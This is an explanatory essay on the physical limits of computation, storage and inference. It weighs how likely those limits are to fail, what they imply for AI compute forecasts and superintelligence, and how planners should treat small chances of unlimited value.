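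Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes an optimistic view. In the story, people with an average IQ of 140 notice that stars are flickering in a pattern. The pattern encodes a picture of about four million bits from another universe, and a second picture arrives ten years later. By then physicists have guessed that the pictures show objects in a space with five dimensions. The third picture forces a major change to their laws of motion, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect.

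Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still favor Newton's theory.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argues that three webcam frames wouldn't even lead to Newton's theory of gravity. Newton held that all masses attract each other, but two apples on a webcam fall side by side without visibly approaching. The pull between apples half a metre apart is a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. To attribute their fall to mass, the agent would have to suppose that an object about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything it could see was out of view.

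Many simpler laws fit the same frames. The ground might pull everything equally, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Even if masses do attract, the video can't show whether the force falls with the square or the cube of the distance. People settled such questions with special equipment and long observation. Henry Cavendish used a sealed case to measure the attraction between metal balls of up to 160 kilograms, and astronomers needed long records of Mercury's orbit to show that Newton's theory was slightly wrong.

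titotal illustrates the problem with pictures of an apple and some grass, and then reveals that both are computer graphics. The software that made them used neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's, so an agent that inferred either theory from the pictures would have been wrong about how the objects in them behaved.

One can defend Yudkowsky's claim by counting bits. Each bit of data can rule out about half of the remaining possibilities. A few frames contain millions of bits, and the equations of general relativity might take only a few thousand to write down. An agent that favoured simple laws could therefore be considering general relativity as a hypothesis fairly early. But it would also have to describe the camera, the planet and the apple, and those descriptions could take far more bits than the equations.

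The bits also have to be relevant to the question. Yudkowsky accepts that we can't learn about a quantity from data that have no connection to it. For a fall of one metre near the Earth, the predictions of Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by at most about a billionth of a metre, while one pixel of a webcam picture might cover a millimetre. Both theories predict the same pixels, so the video can't change the odds between them, however intelligent the agent is. Yudkowsky is probably right that a superintelligence could think of general relativity very early, but titotal is right that it couldn't confirm the theory from the video. Even in the story, people don't fully know the physics of the other universe until they can read about experiments done there.

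A real agent would have much more data than three frames. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit doesn't quite fit Newton's theory, but nobody explained the discrepancy correctly until Einstein in 1915. An agent that had thought of general relativity in 1860 could have found strong support for it in existing records. Today's records also include things the Core Theory doesn't explain, such as dark matter, so an agent might make discoveries about them by reasoning alone. But nobody has records of matter that holds information nearly as densely as the holographic bound allows.

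### What experiments near the Planck scale would take

Physicists expect their theories of gravity and quantum mechanics to fail together at the Planck energy, about 1.2 × 10²⁸ electronvolts for a single particle. A car's tank of petrol contains about that much energy, but it is about 10¹⁵ times more than accelerators have reached in individual collisions.

The best conventional accelerators under test add about 100 million electronvolts to a particle's energy per metre. At that rate, a machine would have to be about 13,000 light-years long to reach the Planck energy. Collisions would also be rare, because the particles would have to pass within roughly a Planck length of each other. With beams as intense as those of the Large Hadron Collider, the wait for one such collision would be more than 10²³ years. A more intelligent agent would surely find a better design, but it would have to improve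 on ours by many orders of magnitude in both energy gain per metre and collision rate.

An agent could test the holographic bound more directly by making a small black hole and measuring how much information comes out as it evaporates. To make a one-kilogram black hole, the agent would have to squeeze that mass into a space far smaller than a proton. The black hole would then evaporate in less than 10⁻¹⁶ seconds and release as much energy as a 20-megaton bomb. The agent would have to capture nearly all of the radiation and measure the subtle correlations between its particles.

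Indirect tests need far fewer resources because small effects can add up. For example, the LHAASO observatory's test of the speed of light was so sensitive because the photons had travelled so far. An agent might look for other natural amplifiers, perhaps in existing data. These tests work only for theories that predict a cumulative effect, and a violation of the holographic bound might not produce one.

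### What no agent inside the universe can know

Some limits on knowledge would remain even if all of present physics were wrong. In the early nineteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of everything, and could therefore work out the whole future. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) proves that no such intellect could exist inside the universe it predicts.

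1. Take all the histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow, whatever those laws are.
2. Call anything an inference device if someone can set it up to consider a yes-or-no question and it later gives an answer. A scientist with a telescope is one, and so is a computer that forecasts the weather. The device is part of the universe, so each history includes both how someone sets it up and what it answers.
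3. A device can infer a fact if there is some way of setting it up that guarantees a correct answer in every history where someone sets it up that way.
4. Now ask the device, "Will your answer be no?" If it answers yes, it is wrong, and if it answers no, it is also wrong.

Every device has at least one fact that it can't reliably infer. Adding more computers doesn't help, because the collection counts as one device and fails on the same question. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, had already shown that such results don't depend on chaos, quantum uncertainty or the values of physical constants. They would apply even to an agent that could send signals faster than light or solve the halting problem.

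A second theorem concerns two devices that people can set up independently. Suppose Bob has to say whether Alice will answer yes, and Alice has to say whether Bob will *not* answer yes. Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so at least one of them must be wrong. Two such devices therefore can't both predict each other reliably.

Wolpert's theorems show that a device can't reliably predict its own answers, though a different device might be able to predict them. They don't identify any law of nature that an agent couldn't discover. The physicist Philippe Binder goes further than the theorems when he suggests, in Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, that because of them physicists can hope only for a "theory of almost everything". Scott Aaronson told the magazine that Wolpert's main point had always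 seemed obvious to him, though he thought it useful to spell out the assumptions. Wolpert's limit is about as secure as a limit can be, but it would hardly restrict an agent that wanted more storage or faster ships.

### Multiplying three probabilities

An agent can gain from a flaw in our physics only if the theory behind a limit is wrong where the limit matters, the correction loosens the limit, and the agent can use the difference. One can estimate the probability of each condition, assuming the previous ones hold, and multiply them.

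For objects close to becoming black holes, the theories behind the holographic bound are incomplete and untested, but several independent calculations give the same entropy for black holes. A 30 per cent chance that the theories give the wrong maximum seems reasonable. Past corrections to storage limits tightened them, but there have been few, so one might also put the chance that the next correction loosens the limit at 30 per cent.

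The chance that an agent could use the difference should be much lower. Arbital gives the example of a pebble thrown on Earth, whose gravity affects the Moon but gives nobody useful control over it. Similarly, loosening the holographic bound wouldn't help without a new way to store data at enormous densities and read it back. If the chance of that is 5 per cent, the overall chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.45 per cent.

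These inputs are judgements, not measurements, so it is worth trying others.

| Case | Theory is wrong where it matters | Correction loosens the limit | Agent can use it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near a black hole, high trust in present physics | 5% | 10% | 1% | 0.005% |
| Near a black hole, middle estimate | 30% | 30% | 5% | 0.45% |
| Near a black hole, low trust in present physics | 60% | 50% | 30% | 9% |
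| One-kilogram memory in ordinary conditions | 0.1% | 30% | 20% | 0.006% |

The last row has a much lower first number because the limit on a one-kilogram memory follows from quantum mechanics and special relativity, which experimenters have tested thoroughly. Its third number is higher than the middle estimate's because an agent could exploit a flaw in ordinary conditions, without going near a black hole.

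Doubling any one of the three probabilities doubles the result. But across the first three rows, the first probability varies by a factor of 12, the second by 5 and the third by 30. Better evidence about what an agent could build would therefore narrow the estimate more than better evidence about either of the other two questions.

Someone who can't decide between the rows should weight each estimate by how likely they think it is and take the average, rather than choose the middle one. If they give 45 per cent weight to each of the first two rows and 10 per cent to the third, the average is about 1.1 per cent. That is more than twice the middle estimate, and about four-fifths of it comes from the row they consider least likely.

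The chance that at least one limit will fail is also higher than the chance that any particular one will. If there were 20 limits, each with an independent 0.45 per cent chance of failing in a way that an agent could use, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 9 per cent. Real limits aren't independent, because many rest on the same few theories. That makes it less likely that at least one will fail, but if relativity turned out to be wrong in a useful way, several limits might fail together.

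## Planning when the limits might be wrong

A 1 per cent chance that a physical limit will fail may matter a great deal to one plan and not at all to another. An engineer laying cable between two data centres can treat the speed of light as a fixed limit, because nobody is likely to find a way past it during the cable's lifetime. Someone planning a civilisation's next billion years has less reason to be sure of the limit, and much more to gain if it is false.

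### How far present technology is from the limits

Most machines are so far below the limits that even a large error in a limit would not affect them. The storage figures below are based on the 25-terabyte hard drive described earlier. The chip figure comes from *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI.

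| What engineers want more of | Today | Limit | Room for improvement | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a spacecraft | 192 km/s (Parker Solar Probe) | 300,000 km/s (speed of light) | 1,600 times | 11 |
| Operations per joule | 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹⁹ (Landauer limit) | 3 million times | 22 |
| Bits in a kilogram | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10²⁵ (one bit per atomic nucleus) | 35 billion times | 35 |
| Bits in a kilogram, within a radius of 10 cm | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁴² (Bekenstein bound) | 10²⁸ times | 93 |
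| Bits within a radius of 10 cm, whatever the mass | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁶⁸ (holographic bound) | 10⁵³ times | 176 |

If drives doubled their capacity per kilogram every two years, they would take 70 years to reach one bit per nucleus and more than a century longer to reach the Bekenstein bound.

### Forecasts for the coming decades

Forethought asks how much further AI could progress if physics were the only limit. It measures progress in effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. For example, a program that needs half as many operations to get the same result doubles effective compute.

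For software, Forethought compares AI training with human learning. It puts a person's lifetime learning at about 10²⁴ operations. If training runs kept growing at their previous rate, a model two generations after GPT-4 would take about 10²⁹. Assuming that each operation is equally useful in both, people learn about 100,000 times more efficiently than that model. Learning could be more efficient than it is in human brains, because people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution searches blindly. Forethought cites an estimate that these factors allow a further improvement of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times. The combined potential improvement is between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ times, with a midpoint of 10¹².

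Forethought cites an estimate that present chip designs could improve about 200-fold. It estimates how far other designs could go from the Landauer limit, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. Combining two 8-bit numbers into one loses 8 bits, and intermediate steps lose a few more, so Forethought assumes 10 erasures per operation. That gives the 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule in the table, though reversible computers might exceed this.

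The third estimate is of how many chips the world could make and power. AI used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity when Forethought made its estimate, and that share could perhaps rise 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold, for a combined increase of 300,000-fold. Collecting all the Sun's light in space would multiply that by another billion.

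Forethought rounds and multiplies these figures to estimate that effective compute could grow about 10²³-fold using energy collected on Earth, or 10³²-fold using the Sun's whole output.

The three estimates differ in reliability. Astronomers know the Sun's output precisely, but the software estimate depends on a series of guesses and spans a factor of a million. If the Landauer limit were ten times too strict, the total would rise from 10²³ to 10²⁴, a small change compared with the uncertainty about software.

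A margin of 10²³ could still run out within a few decades. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, with hardware improving about 1.5-fold, spending on it growing 2.5-fold and software becoming about three times as efficient. If that rate held, growth would use up Forethought's lower total in 23 years and the higher one in 32. Growth will almost certainly slow before then, since continuing at that rate would require covering much of the Earth with solar panels.

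Genewein and colleagues don't give a figure for the ceiling on AI's abilities, and say nobody can forecast it reliably today. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, but warn that the fundamental limits may lie far above what anyone can build. We also can't infer much from the limits about particular achievements, such as curing ageing. For example, even a superintelligence couldn't play provably perfect chess, because that would take an impossibly large search, but chess programs beat every human player while searching only a tiny fraction of the possible games.

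### Surpassing people without new physics

On the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that machines could far surpass people while obeying all the known laws of physics. In their example, a mind running 10,000 times faster than a person would finish a year's thinking in 53 minutes. They add that even small advantages in technology and planning have let some groups dominate others, as when the Spanish conquistadors conquered people whose brains were no different from their own.

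Forethought's figures support the claim about physics. Today's chips would use about 28,000 kilowatt-hours to carry out the 10²⁴ operations of a lifetime's learning, while a brain running on 20 watts for 30 years uses about 5,000. Chips at the Landauer limit would need only as much energy as an electric kettle uses in 11 seconds, so chips could become more than 500,000 times as energy-efficient as the brain without breaking or bypassing that limit.

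The rest of the argument is less secure. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that their speed comparison covers the signals neurons send, not the computation that determines whether a neuron sends one. The conquistadors also had help from smallpox and local allies, so their success isn't a clean test of what a small advantage in planning can do.

A common reply is that practical obstacles will stop progress long before physics does. *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025) quotes the computer scientist's complaint that people discuss superintelligence as an abstract idea and forget that "computation is physical". Genewein and colleagues describe several practical obstacles. Large models can spend more time moving data between chips than computing with it. Developers may run out of good training data, and nobody knows how to test general abilities that exceed those of every human expert. Accidents or public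 anger might lead governments to slow development.

Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But if AI systems could do the research, and effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would take a little over a year to have enough compute to run 18 times as many of them. They would still have to wait for experiments and new factories.

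These obstacles affect when machines might surpass people, and perhaps whether they will, but they don't refute the claim that physics allows it. Someone preparing for the next two or three decades would benefit much more from better estimates of chip supply, energy and the pace of automated research than from a better estimate of whether the holographic bound is true.

### The argument that value is finite

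Over thousands of years, physical limits would restrict even an economy growing at an ordinary rate. Sandberg and Manheim point out that 2 per cent growth for 100,000 years would make the world economy 10⁸⁶⁰ times larger. They argue this is impossible because the speed of light limits how much matter anyone can reach.

1. In 100,000 years, nobody slower than light can get beyond our galaxy and its small neighbours, which have a mass of about 3 × 10⁴² kilograms.
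2. If people turned all of it into more people and needed no food or air, there would be about 4 × 10⁴⁰ of them.
3. Suppose each produced goods worth a million dollars a year. The economy would be about 4 × 10³² times larger than in 2020. Growth of 2 per cent would reach that size in 3,800 years, but settling the far side of the galaxy takes at least 60,000.
4. Further growth would require more matter. A sphere expanding at the speed of light becomes eight times as large when its age doubles, whereas an economy growing at 2 per cent becomes eight times as large every 105 years. The economy must eventually grow more slowly.

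People might also create more value from the same matter, for example by writing better music. Sandberg and Manheim therefore add an argument that covers all kinds of value. In their view, value matters to a decision only if it makes one outcome better than another. A region that can hold N bits has at most 2^N distinguishable states, so the best can be only a finite number of steps above the worst.

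This seems to leave out people who consider some things infinitely more valuable than others. Suppose someone would not give up one human life for any number of bananas. The galaxy has enough mass for about 2 × 10⁴³ bananas, so valuing a life at one banana more than that leads to the same choices as valuing it infinitely. This works when the outcomes are certain but can fail when they are not. Someone who put lives first might give up every banana in the galaxy for a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of saving one life, and a finite value would not justify that trade.

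### How long 2 per cent growth could last

The information limit gives a definite date only if we assume how much information a unit of value needs. Suppose that value grows in proportion to the number of bits a civilisation stores. If it stores N₀ bits today and can store at most N, growth of 2 per cent a year reaches the limit after

t = ln(N/N₀) / ln(1.02) years.

Sandberg and Manheim use the Bekenstein bound to put the galaxy's capacity at about 2.5 × 10¹⁰⁶ bits. (They also give a figure of 10¹³⁴, which they get by multiplying a capacity per cubic centimetre by the galaxy's volume. But the holographic bound depends on surface area, and it allows only about 4 × 10¹¹¹ bits in a sphere of that size.) If N₀ is 10²³ bits, enough to fill 500 million of the hard drives described earlier, the answer is about 9,700 years.

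Errors in the bound change this result surprisingly little. If the galaxy could hold a million times more than the bound allows, growth could continue for only another 700 years. A modest correction to physics therefore wouldn't justify planning for 100,000 years of steady growth.

The assumption about value makes a much bigger difference. A civilisation might instead record its total value as a single number. At 2 per cent annual growth, the number would gain one binary digit every 35 years, so 2.5 × 10¹⁰⁶ bits would be enough for about 9 × 10¹⁰⁷ years. Storage would still be finite, but energy would run out first. The claim that value is finite is therefore much more secure than any estimate of when growth must stop.

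### Decisions that depend on the very long run

One such decision is how much weight to give costs in the distant future. Planners often give future costs less weight, because money invested today would grow and could pay for them later. At 2 per cent a year, a cost 10,000 years away counts about 10⁸⁶ times less than the same cost today. Someone deciding how carefully to bury nuclear waste could then ignore almost any harm to people that far ahead. But no investment can grow 10⁸⁶-fold if the economy of the whole galaxy could be at most 4 × 10³² times larger than ours. Sandberg and Manheim conclude that the discount rate should be very low over such periods. Their argument doesn't affect discounting for the risk that the future never arrives.

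Another question is how quickly to settle other galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of reach. Sandberg and Manheim put the present distance to the cosmic horizon at 14.5 billion light-years. Measured in today's distances, that radius shrinks by one light-year a year, so each year of delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable matter. A civilisation that spent a century making sure its plan was safe would lose about one part in 50 million. Since the loss is so small even if dark energy is constant, the civilisation can decide to take that century without knowing whether dark energy is changing.

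### A small chance of unlimited value

A planner can usually compare actions by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. But suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that physics allows infinite value, perhaps because a civilisation could move to a vacuum where computing never has to end. That chance has infinite expected value, so pursuing it seems better than any finite achievement, even a certain one. The calculation also gives the same result for good and bad ways of pursuing it, since a 10 per cent chance of success and a one-in-a-trillion chance both have infinite expected value.

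A reader raised this objection in an online discussion of Sandberg and Manheim's paper, putting the chance that physicists are wrong about finiteness at more than 0.1 per cent. That is larger than the absurdly small probabilities it might be reasonable to ignore, such as the chance that a stranger will repay the contents of your wallet with astronomical riches.

One author replied that the chance isn't zero, but that physics would have to be wrong in very specific ways. Anyone pursuing infinite value would have to stake everything on those possibilities and neglect the enormous finite value that almost certainly exists. The need for such specific errors is a good reason to lower the probability, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a one-in-a-billion chance of infinite value still has infinite expected value. Neglecting finite value follows from the same calculation, so pointing it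 out shows that the conclusion is unattractive, but not where the reasoning goes wrong.

A better reply, from Sandberg and Manheim's paper, is that the usual reasons for maximising expected value don't apply here. A 60 per cent chance of $200 is worth $120 on average, and someone who takes that gamble 100 times has only about a 2 per cent chance of ending up with less than the $10,000 they would get by taking a certain $100 each time. But nobody can repeat a gamble on what the laws of physics are, so a cautious person may reasonably refuse it.

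A cautious planner who treats a 0.1 per cent chance as if it were 0.001 per cent still gets an infinite result, because any weight above zero gives one. To avoid this, the planner has to give the chance no weight or cap how much an outcome can count.

Giving no weight to the chance that the limits are wrong means ignoring all probabilities below some threshold. Sandberg and Manheim defend a very low threshold with the example of Robert, who thinks he has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of receiving $100 billion. Even if bank statements and newspaper reports multiplied the odds by 10⁵⁰, he would still be almost certain that he hadn't received the money. Sandberg and Manheim argue that a probability is meaningless for decisions if no possible evidence could convince someone that the event had happened. But a 0.1 per cent chance is far above their threshold, which is one divided by the number of quantum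 states of the visible universe, a number with about 4 × 10¹²² digits.

A threshold high enough to exclude a 0.1 per cent chance would also exclude ordinary risks. The chance of dying on a ten-mile car journey is roughly one in ten million, but most people think it is worth wearing a seat belt. The result would also depend on how the planner divides up the possibilities. Ten separate ways for physics to allow unlimited value, each with a 0.05 per cent chance, would all fall below a threshold of 0.1 per cent, although their combined chance is about 0.5 per cent.

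A planner could instead put a ceiling on utility, the number that represents how much an outcome counts. For example, an outcome of value V could have utility V/(V + K), where K is the value of one fully settled galaxy. A settled galaxy then has a utility of 0.5 and infinite value has a utility of 1. A 0.1 per cent chance of infinite value has an expected utility of 0.001, so the planner should prefer the certain galaxy. Choices about small amounts of value hardly change, because utility is nearly proportional to value when V is much smaller than K.

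The drawback is that even very large gains add almost no value near the ceiling. A planner who was sure of 1,000 galaxies would turn down a million times as many if the offer carried a 0.2 per cent risk of losing everything. The choice of K also matters. If K were the value of a million galaxies, the 0.1 per cent chance of infinite value would be worth about 1,000 times as much as the certain galaxy. The planner has to choose K on ethical grounds, since physics doesn't determine it.

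The remaining option is to accept that infinite value comes first and choose whichever action makes it most likely. This at least ranks the actions, and for now it might lead to sensible choices, such as surviving and doing more physics. But it would also mean giving up a guaranteed galaxy for an extra one-in-a-trillion chance of infinite value. If infinite suffering is possible too, the planner has to subtract one infinity from another, which has no definite answer.

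Capping utility seems the best of these options because it leaves everyday choices alone and still takes a 0.1 per cent chance into account. It also keeps expected utility finite, which isn't guaranteed even if value is finite under every possible theory of physics. Suppose a planner without a cap gives a 1/2 chance to a maximum value of 2, a 1/4 chance to a maximum of 4, a 1/8 chance to a maximum of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite.

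### Using a limit in a plan

Few plans raise these problems. For most purposes, four steps are enough.

1. Write down exactly what the limit forbids and what it rests on.
2. Estimate the chance that someone will break the limit or go round it while the plan still matters.
3. Work out the best decision if the limit holds and the best decision if it fails. If they are the same, stop there.
4. If they differ, find out how likely failure would have to be to change the decision. A precaution that costs C and prevents a loss of L is worth taking when the chance of that loss is greater than C/L.

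The probabilities below are rough judgements, but in most rows they could be several times higher without changing the decision.

| Decision | Limit and what it rests on | Chance of failure in time | Would failure change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing chips for 2030 | Landauer limit: the second law | Under 0.01% | No, because chips are still millions of times above the minimum energy |
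| Laying a cable for share traders | Speed of light: a symmetry | Under 0.1% | Yes, but the chance is too small to justify waiting |
| Planning a data archive for the next century | Holographic bound: a conjecture | Under 0.1% | No, because other limits apply first |
| Taking a century to check a plan for settling galaxies | Cosmic horizon: a circumstance | Perhaps 30% | No, because the delay costs so little |

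Choosing the length of an encryption key involves all four steps. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. If a computer at room temperature erased one bit for each value it tried, testing them all at the Landauer limit would take about 10¹⁸ joules, or 1 per cent of the electricity the world uses in a year. Doing the same for a 256-bit key would take about two billion times the energy contained in the Sun's mass.

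The longer key therefore looks unbreakable by trial and error, but the Landauer limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer might avoid it, and a quantum computer would need about as many steps to find a 256-bit key as an ordinary computer needs for a 128-bit one. The chance that either will matter during the key's lifetime is hard to estimate. But using 256 bits instead of 128 takes very little extra computation, and losing the secrets could do great harm, so C/L is tiny and the longer key is worth choosing even if that chance is very small.
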